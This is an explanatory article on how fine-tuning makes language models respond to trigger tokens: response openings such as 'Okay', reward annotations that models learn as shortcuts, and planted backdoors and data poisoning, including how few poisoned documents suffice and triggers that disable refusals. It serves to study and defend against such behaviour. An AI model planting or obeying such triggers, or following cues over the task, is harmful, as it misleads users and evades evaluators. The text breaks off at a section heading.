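# How fine-tuned language models learn to change behaviour when a trigger token appears

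## What a trigger is and how training can create one

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions or writing code. They usually want the resulting change in behaviour to apply everywhere, but fine-tuning can also produce a change that appears only when the text contains a certain word, phrase, label or formatting mark. A trigger is a feature of the text that switches a trained model to a different behaviour. Papers on the subject often say "cue" instead, sometimes in a narrower sense. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how models come to abandon correct answers, uses the word only for added text that points to one answer option without giving real evidence for it.

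### Tokens, templates and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning methods, writes as

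P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Each token is an input to every prediction after it. The formula does not distinguish a token that states the task from one that happens to be there, so an incidental word can change the reply.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example replies. Lambert notes that developers normally leave the prompt out of the training loss, so the model is trained to predict replies, not users' questions. It still receives the prompt as input, though, and can use anything in it that helps predict the reply. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The most common version in studies of triggers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against a reference model. Many experiments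 with either method train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original model fixed. This takes less compute, so a researcher can train dozens of versions that differ in one detail of the data.

A chat conversation has a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user messages and assistant replies, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template is the code that produces this sequence, using special tokens to mark where each message begins and whose it is. The sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then starts to write.

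### Where a trigger can sit

Most of the research concerns triggers in the user's prompt. For example, the developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger in its pretraining data, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this trigger as a test case because both the phrase and its effect are fully known.

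A trigger can also sit in the system prompt or the template, where the user may never see it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents whose system prompt records the user's name, location and IP address. For some of these agents, the trigger is one particular location, and every other field has an ordinary value. Someone reading only the user's messages would notice nothing odd.

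The last place a trigger can appear is the model's own reply. The first few tokens, called the response opening, become input for the rest of the reply and can act as a trigger for it. Because the model generates this trigger itself, the trigger appears only with some probability.

### Two things training can change

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a reply into two factors. With x for the prompt, c for the opening and y for the rest of the reply,

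p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

The first factor is how likely the model is to begin with c, and the second is how it continues after c. Training can make an opening more likely or change what follows it, and either change can produce the same rise in a benchmark score.

Suppose a hypothetical model begins 10% of its replies to maths problems with a certain opening. It gets 80% of the problems right after that opening and 40% after any other, so its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. Now suppose training raises the opening's probability from 10% to 60% without changing how the model continues from any given opening. Accuracy rises to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. If the opening had stayed at 10%, even perfect answers after it would have raised accuracy only to 46%.

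An experimenter can isolate the second factor by prefilling, which means supplying the first tokens of the reply and letting the model continue from them. In the invented case, this would give 80% without any training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found a similar result in a real model, Olmo-3-7B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model answered 42% correctly with no prefill and 78% when its reply had to begin with a full stop, a paragraph break and the word "Okay". A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, reached 75%.

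They also found, in further measurements, that most of that training's effect was in the first factor. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the favoured opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and raised the probability of a different opening from 0.04 to 0.58 in the larger Qwen3-14B. The predictions of the original and trained models differed most at the first two tokens of a reply and little afterwards. The original Olmo model matched the trained one's accuracy when it continued from openings the trained one had written. The finding covers reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model (one with no fine-tuning yet). It does not hold for every model, since none of the openings they tried on Llama-3.1-8B helped.

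The same researchers also changed the second factor by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a body of training text and retraining Olmo from an earlier checkpoint. With "Chicken" prefilled as the opening, the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The word has nothing to do with mathematics, so the association must have come from the training data.

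For a trigger in the user's or the system prompt, the first factor does not depend on the model, because whoever writes the prompt decides whether the trigger appears. Training can change only what the model generates after the prompt.

### Deliberate, planted and accidental triggers

Some triggers are features intended for users. CTRL, a 2019 language model, was trained on text that began with labels such as "Wikipedia" so that users could steer it with the same labels.

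Others are backdoors, where a trigger and the behaviour it causes are planted in a model that still behaves normally on ordinary inputs. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces backdoors in neural networks to work by Geigel in 2013, and notes that a trigger can be a single string, fragments scattered over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model again. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples are poisoned: they contain a meaningless two-word phrase and a target reply that agrees with the user. The clean examples contain neither. After training, the model agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion when the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly,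 as it would have without the backdoor.

Searching for such a phrase by trial and error is hopeless. Khilar's phrase is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length. The auditor would also not know how long the phrase is.

Training can create a trigger by accident. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from three families, on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each correct option carried the annotation "(Reward: 5)" and each wrong one "(Reward: 0)", and every training label was correct. The annotations stand in for text that can be left in real training data, such as quality labels or scores from an automatic grader. The models learned a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data by using an incidental feature instead of doing the task. Jia and Wu did not measure how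 often real training data contains annotations this predictive.

A feature that predicts the right behaviour in training does not always become a trigger. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents that could either search the web or run code. When a marker had accompanied the factual questions in training, adding it to maths problems made the agents search needlessly. When a marker had accompanied the maths problems instead, adding it to the main set of factual questions led to almost no needless code, although the imbalance in the data was the same. During training the agents had improved steadily on the factual questions but hardly at all on the maths problems, which may be why only the first marker became a trigger.

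A model can also acquire a trigger from data in which the trigger never occurs. *Many Biases, One Circuit* fine-tuned a base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. Afterwards, the model gave up correct answers to follow cues when the question came in chat format. Training on the same texts without the chat roles did not strengthen the effect. Apparently, the base model already had the mechanism for following cues, and learning to be an assistant activated it. Accidental triggers thus have at least two sources, a correlation in the fine-tuning data and a tendency left over from pretraining. Finding that a model follows a trigger does not show which one is responsible.

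### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the trigger

If the question "What is 2+2?" has "(Reward: 5)" beside the option 4, a model can answer correctly by adding or by choosing the option marked with the 5. In Jia and Wu's main experiment, the two rules give the same answer on every training example, so the correct labels do not favour adding. A test set drawn from the same source would not show which rule the model had learned. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) makes the general point that a shortcut can score well on data that resembles the training set and still fail elsewhere.

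Testing the models without annotations does not show whether they follow annotations when they are present. Without them, Jia and Wu's models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly on average, within about 8 points of models trained without annotations. A tester would reasonably conclude that they could do the task. They could, but when Jia and Wu moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option, the same models chose that option on 97–100% of the questions. The models had learned both to do the task and to follow the annotation, and a tester can find out which rule decides the answer only by using questions on which the two rules disagree.

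The same holds for backdoors, except that an auditor has to find the planted phrase before moving it. Jia and Wu could already see the annotation they needed to move.

### Measuring a trigger

The activation rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the trained behaviour appears; security papers call it the attack success rate. The leakage rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behaviour appears. In *How to train your model organism*, a paper on building models with known flaws for research, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) define both rates on matched sets of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. They ask for both because a high activation rate alone is weak evidence that the model is responding to the trigger, since it may have learned to show the behaviour all the time.

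*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) shows why it matters how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. Separate copies of Qwen3-8B were trained to show the same behaviour, each in response to a different trigger phrase. With the best phrases, the behaviour appeared on 94–95% of inputs containing the trigger and on 0–18% of the rest. With certain medical phrases, it appeared on 28–29% of inputs without the trigger. A model trained to show the behaviour without any trigger did so on 32% of inputs, so training with those medical phrases did little to confine the behaviour to inputs containing them.

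When the trigger marks an answer, the useful measure is the cue-follow rate, which is how often a model picks a wrong answer because the trigger marks it. Jia and Wu recommend testing four placements of the trigger while keeping the question, the options and the correct answer the same.

| Placement of the trigger | Model that only does the task | Model that follows the trigger | What the tester learns |
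|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Answers correctly | Falls back on whatever else it has learned | Accuracy without the trigger; for a planted behaviour, leakage |
| On the correct option | Answers correctly | Answers correctly | Nothing that separates the two models |
| On a wrong option | Answers correctly | Picks the marked option | Cue-follow rate, which is the activation rate for this kind of trigger |
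| On every option | Answers correctly | Has no single option to follow | Whether the model can still do the task with the trigger in view |

In the last placement, with "(Reward: 5)" on every option, the versions of Qwen3 and Llama trained on annotated data kept 80% and 74% accuracy, while Gemma's accuracy fell to 37%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A cue-follow rate also needs a baseline. A model that gets 80% of five-option questions right and spreads its errors evenly will choose the marked wrong option 5% of the time by chance. Jia and Wu's comparison models, fine-tuned on the same questions without annotations, chose it 12–16% of the time in the main test, so the annotation had some influence even on them. Another Qwen3 model, fine-tuned only on general instructions and never on an annotated question, followed the misplaced annotation 59.7% of the time. Jia and Wu infer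 that part of the gap between the annotated and unannotated models may exist because fine-tuning on the questions without annotations suppresses an existing habit of following them. They did not run the same test on the base models before fine-tuning, which would have shown how much of the habit fine-tuning created.

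## Training-data edits that turn a response opening into a trigger

The annotation in Jia and Wu's data became a trigger because it happened to predict the answer. Developers can create the same kind of association on purpose by attaching a label to every training text of a certain kind, then supplying that label later to get similar text. The first such labels were placed at the start of a document, and later ones at the start of the model's own reply.

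### Labels trained on purpose

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a "control code" naming the source at the start of every training sequence. With c for the code, the model learned

p(x | c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c),

which is the ordinary next-token formula with the code as an extra input at every step. When the prompt was "A knife", the code "Horror" produced a scene with a scream and a spider, and the code "Reviews" produced a product review with a rating of 4.0. The codes cost almost nothing to make, because the researchers took them from information that already came with the text, such as its web address or the name of the forum.

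Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled quality instead of source. An automatic classifier scored each sentence of the pretraining data, and the researchers put a token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. To generate text, they started the model from the "good" token. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way. Labelling gave a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than deleting the toxic text, presumably because the model could still learn from text it was not supposed to imitate. The models were small (124 million parameters). The classifier that labelled the training data also scored the output, so part of the drop may come from toxic text that the classifier misses.

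In both of these methods a person supplies the label, but in *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had the model generate it. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on replies that began with a "refuse" token if they were refusals and a "respond" token otherwise. The training data also included harmless questions that resemble ones a model should refuse. On a test set of these harmless questions and ones the model should refuse, the tokens raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary refusals, from 0.918 to 0.940. Refusals of the harmless questions fell from 18% to 13%. Without the harmless look-alikes in the training data, the model refused about a third of such questions with or without the tokens.

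A developer can also adjust how often the model refuses, without retraining it, by using the probability it assigns to the "refuse" token. The system emits the token whenever this probability exceeds a threshold T, so lowering T produces more refusals. Separate tokens for five kinds of refusal make this control more precise. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two of the five raised refusals of those kinds by 5 and 8 percentage points and left refusals of harmless questions at about 12%. With a single token for all refusals, the same threshold raised refusals of harmless questions to 23%.

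The reply usually matches the token, but not always. A judge model classed 1,019 replies that began with "refuse" as refusals and 29 as answers. Of the replies that began with "respond", it classed 277 as answers and 46 as refusals. This gives an activation rate of 97% and a leakage rate of 14%. However, the model generated these tokens itself, so the question influenced both the token and the reply. Suppressing a token is a cleaner test of its effect. When Jain and colleagues suppressed the token for one kind of refusal, refusals of that kind usually fell and the others barely changed. The exception was questions that treat the model as a person, for which the model often used the token for another kind of refusal instead.

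More recent work uses short cues to control how long a model reasons. Wang and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who append the word "Wait" to make a model reason for longer, and Yang and colleagues (2026), who combine a deliberative opening with the formatting that normally ends the reasoning, which produces reasoning of intermediate length.

### Searching for openings that already work

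"Okay" acts like a control code in Olmo-3-7B, though nobody designed it as one. As described earlier, prefilling a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay" made the base model about as accurate on MATH-500 as its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tried this prefill after finding that, when Olmo wrote its own openings, 50% of its correct replies began with the full stop and paragraph break, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones.

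They then looked for effective openings without using the correct answers. They started with beam search, which extends many candidate openings one token at a time and keeps the most probable. Using 100 training problems, they kept 40 candidates at each step, stopped at two tokens and retained the 20 most probable openings.

Next, they had the model answer 30 problems 16 times each with every opening and measured how far the answers agreed. The measure was entropy,

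H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the 16 replies that gave answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0 bits. If eight give one answer and eight another, it is 1 bit, and if all 16 differ, it is 4 bits. The researchers chose the opening with the lowest average entropy, which for Olmo was 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits with no prefill.

This works only if a model that keeps reaching the same answer is usually right, as Olmo was. When the researchers graded 500 two-token openings against the correct answers, the best scored 78.4% and the one they had chosen scored 77.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest-entropy candidate was the end-of-text token. No opening they tried raised Llama's accuracy above 2% with the same prompt, and the grader could not extract an answer from 94% of its replies without a prefill. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy reached 19%, but every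 opening they tried lowered it.

"Okay" lengthened Olmo's replies from 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average, but the extra length does not seem to explain the higher accuracy. Some other openings produced replies twice as long as the "Okay" replies and scored below no prefill at all. "Okay" also kept its advantage when the researchers cut all replies to the same length, from 1,000 tokens upwards. The paragraph break alone was almost as good, at 77%, because the model follows it with "Okay" 95% of the time. When a random token followed the break instead, accuracy was between 33% and 47%.

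Opening with "Okay" improved Olmo's chance of solving a problem on any one attempt, but did little to extend the range of problems it could solve. Given 16 attempts at each, the model solved 94.0% of the problems at least once with no prefill and 95.4% with "Okay".

Reinforcement learning had much the same effect, since it mainly made this opening more likely. To test whether the opening accounts for the gain, Wang and colleagues let one model write the start of the reply, up to two tokens past the first blank line, then had either the same model or the other one finish it.

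| Model that wrote the opening | Model that continued | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL-trained | 43.7% |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 75.1% |
| RL-trained | Base | 77.7% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on which model wrote the opening. In a separate test, the researchers edited a single weight matrix in the base model's last layer so that the model produced the opening by itself. This recovered much of the gain without reinforcement learning.

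Developers usually fine-tune a model in several stages before reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not do so here. Those stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out. An opening also improves accuracy less after such stages. Prefilling "Okay" raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has been through them, by only 1.6 points, from 92.1% to 93.7%.

### Editing the data and retraining

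"Okay" may have got its effect from Olmo's mid-training data, a selected mix used after the main pretraining. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in that data, which are long worked solutions written by other models. This is only a correlation, because "Okay" might work due to how people use it in ordinary conversation, and the traces might begin with it for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues therefore retrained the model from the same checkpoint on three versions of a 10-billion-token mix, keeping the document order and random seed the same. The first version was the original text. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken", as described earlier. The third kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," wherever it began a paragraph in a collection of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with each word prefilled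 after a paragraph break.

| Training text | No prefill | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| The same, with "Question:" replaced by "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

All the figures are lower than the released model's because these runs used a tenth of its mid-training data. With the original text, a prefilled "Chicken" led the model to ignore an algebra problem and invent one about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it solved the algebra problem. It still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

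Removing "okay" from the data did not remove its effect. Training cut p(c | x), the probability that the model would write the word after a paragraph break, from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. But it left p(y | x, c), the behaviour after the word, intact, so the model reasoned as before when the researchers supplied "okay". The association probably predated the edit, since "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining. The effect disappeared only when the third version gave the word a new use. The model then followed "Okay" with a question of its own and almost never solved the problem it was given. Deleting the examples that contain an unwanted trigger may likewise not be enough to remove its effect, and the model may need examples in which something else follows the trigger.

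The retraining results support a causal claim, which the 83% figure cannot. The first two runs differed only in the replaced word, so training on the edited text must have caused the rise in accuracy after "Chicken". Accuracy with no prefill also rose, by 9.5 points, for reasons the researchers did not establish, but a general improvement of that size cannot explain the rise of almost 35 points after "Chicken".

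The experiment shows that training data can give an arbitrary word this effect, but not that the mid-training traces gave "Okay" its effect in the released model. Two results suggest the traces are not the whole explanation. The effect survived the word's removal, and "Hmm" worked almost as well as "Okay" on the original mix (30.4% against 31.9%) even though it opens only 13 of about 148,600 traces. The model may have extended the association to similar words or learned it earlier.

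Each version of the data was used for only one training run, but this is a less serious weakness because the pattern recurred elsewhere. With the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" was 76.9% after the replacement, compared with 18.2% for a model trained on unedited text. In SmolLM3-3B, trained on a mix with 10% reasoning traces, the replacement raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.4% to 25.8%, and giving "Okay" a new use cut its accuracy from 25.9% to 2.4%. Replacing "alright" with "duck" produced the same pattern in both models, though in SmolLM3 "duck" was still weaker than the established openings.

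The same method works on a trigger in the prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token mix and then tested the model with no prefill. After the edit, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" and from 12.2% to 14.9% with "Think step by step". Accuracy was low throughout, and some of the gain may be general because accuracy improved with both phrases. Still, a phrase that doesn't describe a way of reasoning worked at least as well after the edit as one that does, so part of the effect of "step by step" may also come from the text that follows it in training.

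### Where the word stands

A trained word acts as a trigger only in some positions. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's reply, accuracy was 69–71%, compared with 38% without it. At the start of the third to sixth paragraphs, it lowered accuracy to 23–30%. In SmolLM3, the effect also depended on the text just before the word. After the edit that gave "Okay" a new use, the word did not work as a trigger after a paragraph break, but it still gave 25.0% accuracy after the tag that opens the reasoning traces in that model's training data. The edit had changed what followed "Okay" at the start of paragraphs but had not affected the word's association with the tag.

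The researchers examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each token. They collected about 48,500 hidden states from training documents of known origin, then compared them with hidden states taken at regular points in each of Olmo's replies, finding the ten closest matches for each point. When the reply was prefilled with "Chicken", 36% of the matches came from reasoning traces in the model trained on the original text, compared with 79% in the model trained on the edited text. Prefilling "Okay" in the
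latter model gave 77%. Inserting "Okay" raised this share wherever it was placed, but the increase lasted through the next 128 tokens only when "Okay" was in the first two paragraphs, where accuracy also improved.

These similarities describe what changes inside the model but do not show that the change causes the better answers. For example, the opening "Problem" moved the hidden states towards training documents about how to plan a solution, but the model then restated the task, listed steps and often never calculated anything, and its accuracy with this opening was 6.3%.

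### Openings and refusal

Refusals depend even more visibly on their first words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 97% of the time. When they prefilled the replies of the base models, which have had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed largely by making the opening more likely.

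On harmful text, the next-token predictions of the base and chat models differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, which suggests that safety training mainly changed how replies open. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies do not start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces any other opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little, because a reply that has begun as a refusal tends to continue as one. Preference data whose signal lies early in the reply would also concentrate learning on the opening tokens.

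A refusal opening can also make a model refuse safe requests. Wang and colleagues tested the Olmo base model on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones worded to resemble them. With no prefill, it refused 56% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. With "I'm sorry" prefilled, it refused 99% of the unsafe requests but also 89% of the safe ones, including a question about how to stop a Python process. The paragraph break and "Okay", chosen for mathematics, worked better, and the model refused 82% of the unsafe requests and 4% of the safe ones. In the example replies, it considered what the user was asking before deciding whether to refuse. The two Qwen3 base models they tried did not show this benefit, so "Okay" does not have the same effect in every model. Some openings weaken refusal, and Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that fine-tuning on replies that only express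 agreement can have a similar effect.

One remedy is to train refusals that do not depend on the opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply opens harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. After a harmful opening, the original model went on to produce harmful text in 42–57% of cases, depending on the opening's length, compared with 3–5% for the retrained model. In a general comparison against an older model, the retrained model had a win rate of 49.5%, down from 51.8% for the original.

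Another remedy, tested by Qi and colleagues, is a fine-tuning objective that resists changes in the model's predictions, most strongly for the first five tokens of a reply. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the new objective the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. They also fine-tuned models on data that taught them to stop refusing when the user's prompt contained a trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger worked 90.9% of the time in Llama and 82.3% in Gemma. The new objective reduced these rates to 10.9% and 1.9%. Since it mainly constrained the first five tokens, the trigger had probably worked in large part by changing how the reply began.

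Later defences also concentrate on the opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes methods that guard the first two or five tokens while the model writes, and notes that their decisions on borderline requests are unstable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) is more like the refusal tokens of 2024. It replaces the fixed refusal phrase with a short written assessment of the request, followed by a decision that determines the kind of reply. The trained model's predictions differ from an unaligned model's throughout the assessment, and most around the decision. The two models' predictions then gradually converge, much as those of Olmo and its RL-trained version did after "Okay".

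## How reliable and how frequent a trigger must be before a model depends on it

Wang and colleagues replaced a word everywhere it occurred, so their results do not show how reliable an association must be, or how often it must appear in training, before a model depends on it. Reliability and frequency are separate, since an annotation can always be right but occur in few training examples. Jia and Wu varied the two in separate experiments.

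### An annotation that is always right

The table sets out the earlier "What is 2+2?" example as a training item, and the same item with the annotation moved for testing.

| | In training | With the annotation moved |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: 3 | (Reward: 0) | (Reward: 0) |
| Option B: 4 | (Reward: 5) | (Reward: 0) |
| Option C: 5 | (Reward: 0) | (Reward: 5) |
| Correct answer | B | B |
| Answer from following the annotation | B | C |

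The real items came from CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Jia and Wu used 8,000 of them to train LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained four adapters per model, one for each annotation word: "Reward", "Score", "Temperature" and the invented word "Florp". The cue-follow rate of 97–100% reported earlier holds across all twelve adapters, so "Florp" worked about as well as "Reward".

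The word's meaning was therefore unnecessary, but all four words came with numbers, and the model may have preferred a 5 to a 0 whatever the number measured. That can't be the whole explanation, because another Qwen3 adapter learned to follow a short descriptive phrase added to the correct option in training data that had no numbers. When Jia and Wu moved the phrase to a wrong option, the model chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model trained without the phrase.

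The models also followed the annotation on questions they would otherwise have got right. Jia and Wu compared the scores that Qwen3 and Gemma gave each option letter on 294 questions. On about 80% of them, the same adapter scored the correct option highest without the annotation and the marked wrong option highest with it. When the annotation marked a random option, the models chose that option 99–100% of the time, and their accuracy dropped to 22–26%, roughly how often the annotation marked the correct answer.

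In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a single added token could similarly control a text classifier. They trained a model on data in which a date appeared only in texts of one class, then added a date to every text in a test set of 25,000. The model assigned 24,686 of them to that class, compared with 14,003 for the base model. When they paired the date with the other class in training, the model assigned 24,488 texts to that class instead.

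### Lowering the reliability

Jia and Wu next made the annotation unreliable. It marked the correct option with probability p and a randomly chosen wrong one otherwise. The training label was always correct, so whenever the annotation was wrong, training favoured doing the task over following the annotation.

Qwen3 was trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with an annotation that marked the correct option with probability p, set to 0.5 or 1.0, and with three runs at each value. The model followed a misplaced annotation on 5.3% of questions at p = 0.5 and on 94.6% at p = 1.0, while its accuracy without the annotation fell only from 91.0% to 86.0%. The model made almost no use of the annotation at p = 0.5, even though it was still informative, since on a four-option question it would mark the correct option half the time and any particular wrong one about 17% of the time.

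In a finer sweep of reliability levels on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Jia and Wu converted to multiple choice, cue-following rose steeply at high reliability. The estimated midpoint of the rise was p = 0.88 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen3 and 0.94 for Gemma. A model can thus follow an annotation about half the time even if the annotation was wrong in about one training example in nine.

On these problems, the models' accuracy without the annotation also fell, from 81–87% at p = 0.5 to 32–41% at p = 1.0. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for the values of p in between.

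| Reliability of the annotation in training | Qwen3 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66.8% | 80.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.95 | 62.6% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.98 | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.0% |

Testing without annotations would show that something had gone wrong in the maths runs, but would show little on CommonsenseQA and ARC. Jia and Wu do not say what caused the difference, because the maths runs also used a different prompt template, learning rate and text length. It may have arisen because the models had more to learn in maths. Before fine-tuning, they scored only 9–16% on the maths problems in this format, and more than half of their outputs contained no readable answer. A perfectly reliable annotation would have let them fit the training data without learning to choose the right number.

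The size of the adapter made little difference in the GSM8K sweep. A LoRA adapter's "rank" sets how many weights it adds, and cue-following at ranks 2 and 32 differed by at most 10 points at all but one level of reliability. Mateos Salles and colleagues did find an effect of rank, but its direction depended on the strength of the trigger. Higher ranks increased reliance on the trigger when it was one added token per text, but generally reduced it when the added tokens amounted to 10% of the text's length.

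### Changing the words, the format and the instructions

Any of the four words worked in training, but the word used at test time mattered. Jia and Wu took the Qwen3 adapter trained on "Reward" and changed only the word in the misplaced annotation. It followed "points" on 96.0% of questions, "score" on 92.7%, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. The model seems to have learned something broader than the exact string, and words close in meaning to "reward" triggered the behaviour most often. This ranking did not hold everywhere. In a separate test with other prompt templates, Gemma followed "temperature" on 95.3% of questions. "Cost" had a much stronger effect on Llama (68% on average, with large differences between runs) than on Qwen3 (26%).

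The dependence also transferred to formats the Qwen3 adapter had never seen in training. The adapter followed a misplaced quality label on 80.0% of questions, a reward-model score on 86.0%, a star rating on 91.3% and a score out of ten on 97.7%. Maths problems with no options to mark were affected too. After the instruction "You will receive 5 reward for answering 42", a Qwen3 adapter trained on CommonsenseQA answered 42 on 79.5% of problems, 52 percentage points more than the comparison model. All the formats were synthetic and each result comes from one training run, but the results suggest that removing one kind of score from a prompt may not stop a model from following another.

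An explicit correctness label could compete with the reward annotation. When the right option was labelled "(Correct answer)" and a wrong one carried the reward, Qwen3 chose the option with the reward on only 13.8% of questions. The correctness label is also an annotation, so this result doesn't show that the model preferred truth to reward.

Telling the models to ignore the annotation hardly helped. With this instruction in the prompt, Qwen3 still followed the misplaced annotation on 97.0% of 300 questions, and Gemma followed it on all of them. Qwen3 got nine questions right, compared with four without the instruction. Models trained without annotations and given the same instruction answered 78.0% and 86.3% correctly. Jia and Wu tried only one wording in this test, so another might work better.

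They also put an instruction to ignore the annotation into every training example, and cue-following stayed above 99%. This is a weak test of whether such training can work, because the annotation was always right, so training never penalised the model for disobeying the instruction. Examples with wrong annotations would penalise disobedience, and the reliability sweep suggests that they reduce cue-following, at least when they are common enough.

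### How many examples it takes

To vary frequency alone, Jia and Wu kept the annotation perfectly reliable but included it in only some of the CommonsenseQA training examples. The table shows accuracy when the annotation marked a wrong option.

| Share of training examples with the annotation | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| 2% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
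| 10% | 10.4% | 8.0% |

The 1% setting had 61 annotated examples out of 6,000. Without the annotation, accuracy stayed above 81% in every mixture. The exact size of the first drop is uncertain because the 0% models had a larger test set and each setting had only one training run, but the decline continued at every step.

The total number of examples in these mixtures was fixed, so the number of annotated examples and their share of the data rose together, and the results cannot show which of the two matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the total in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The trigger worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The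 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller models also barely changed the number of poisoned documents needed.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the number of harmless instructions in the data from 1,000 to 100,000. The activation rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. However, the data always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, which are the examples that most directly oppose the backdoor. The experiment therefore does not show whether a large surplus of those refusals would weaken the trigger.

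In a further experiment, with a trigger that switches the model from English to German, the model needed more poisoned examples overall when each training batch contained more of them. Denser batches provide fewer separate weight updates on poisoned data for the same number of poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of these updates.

### When the share matters instead

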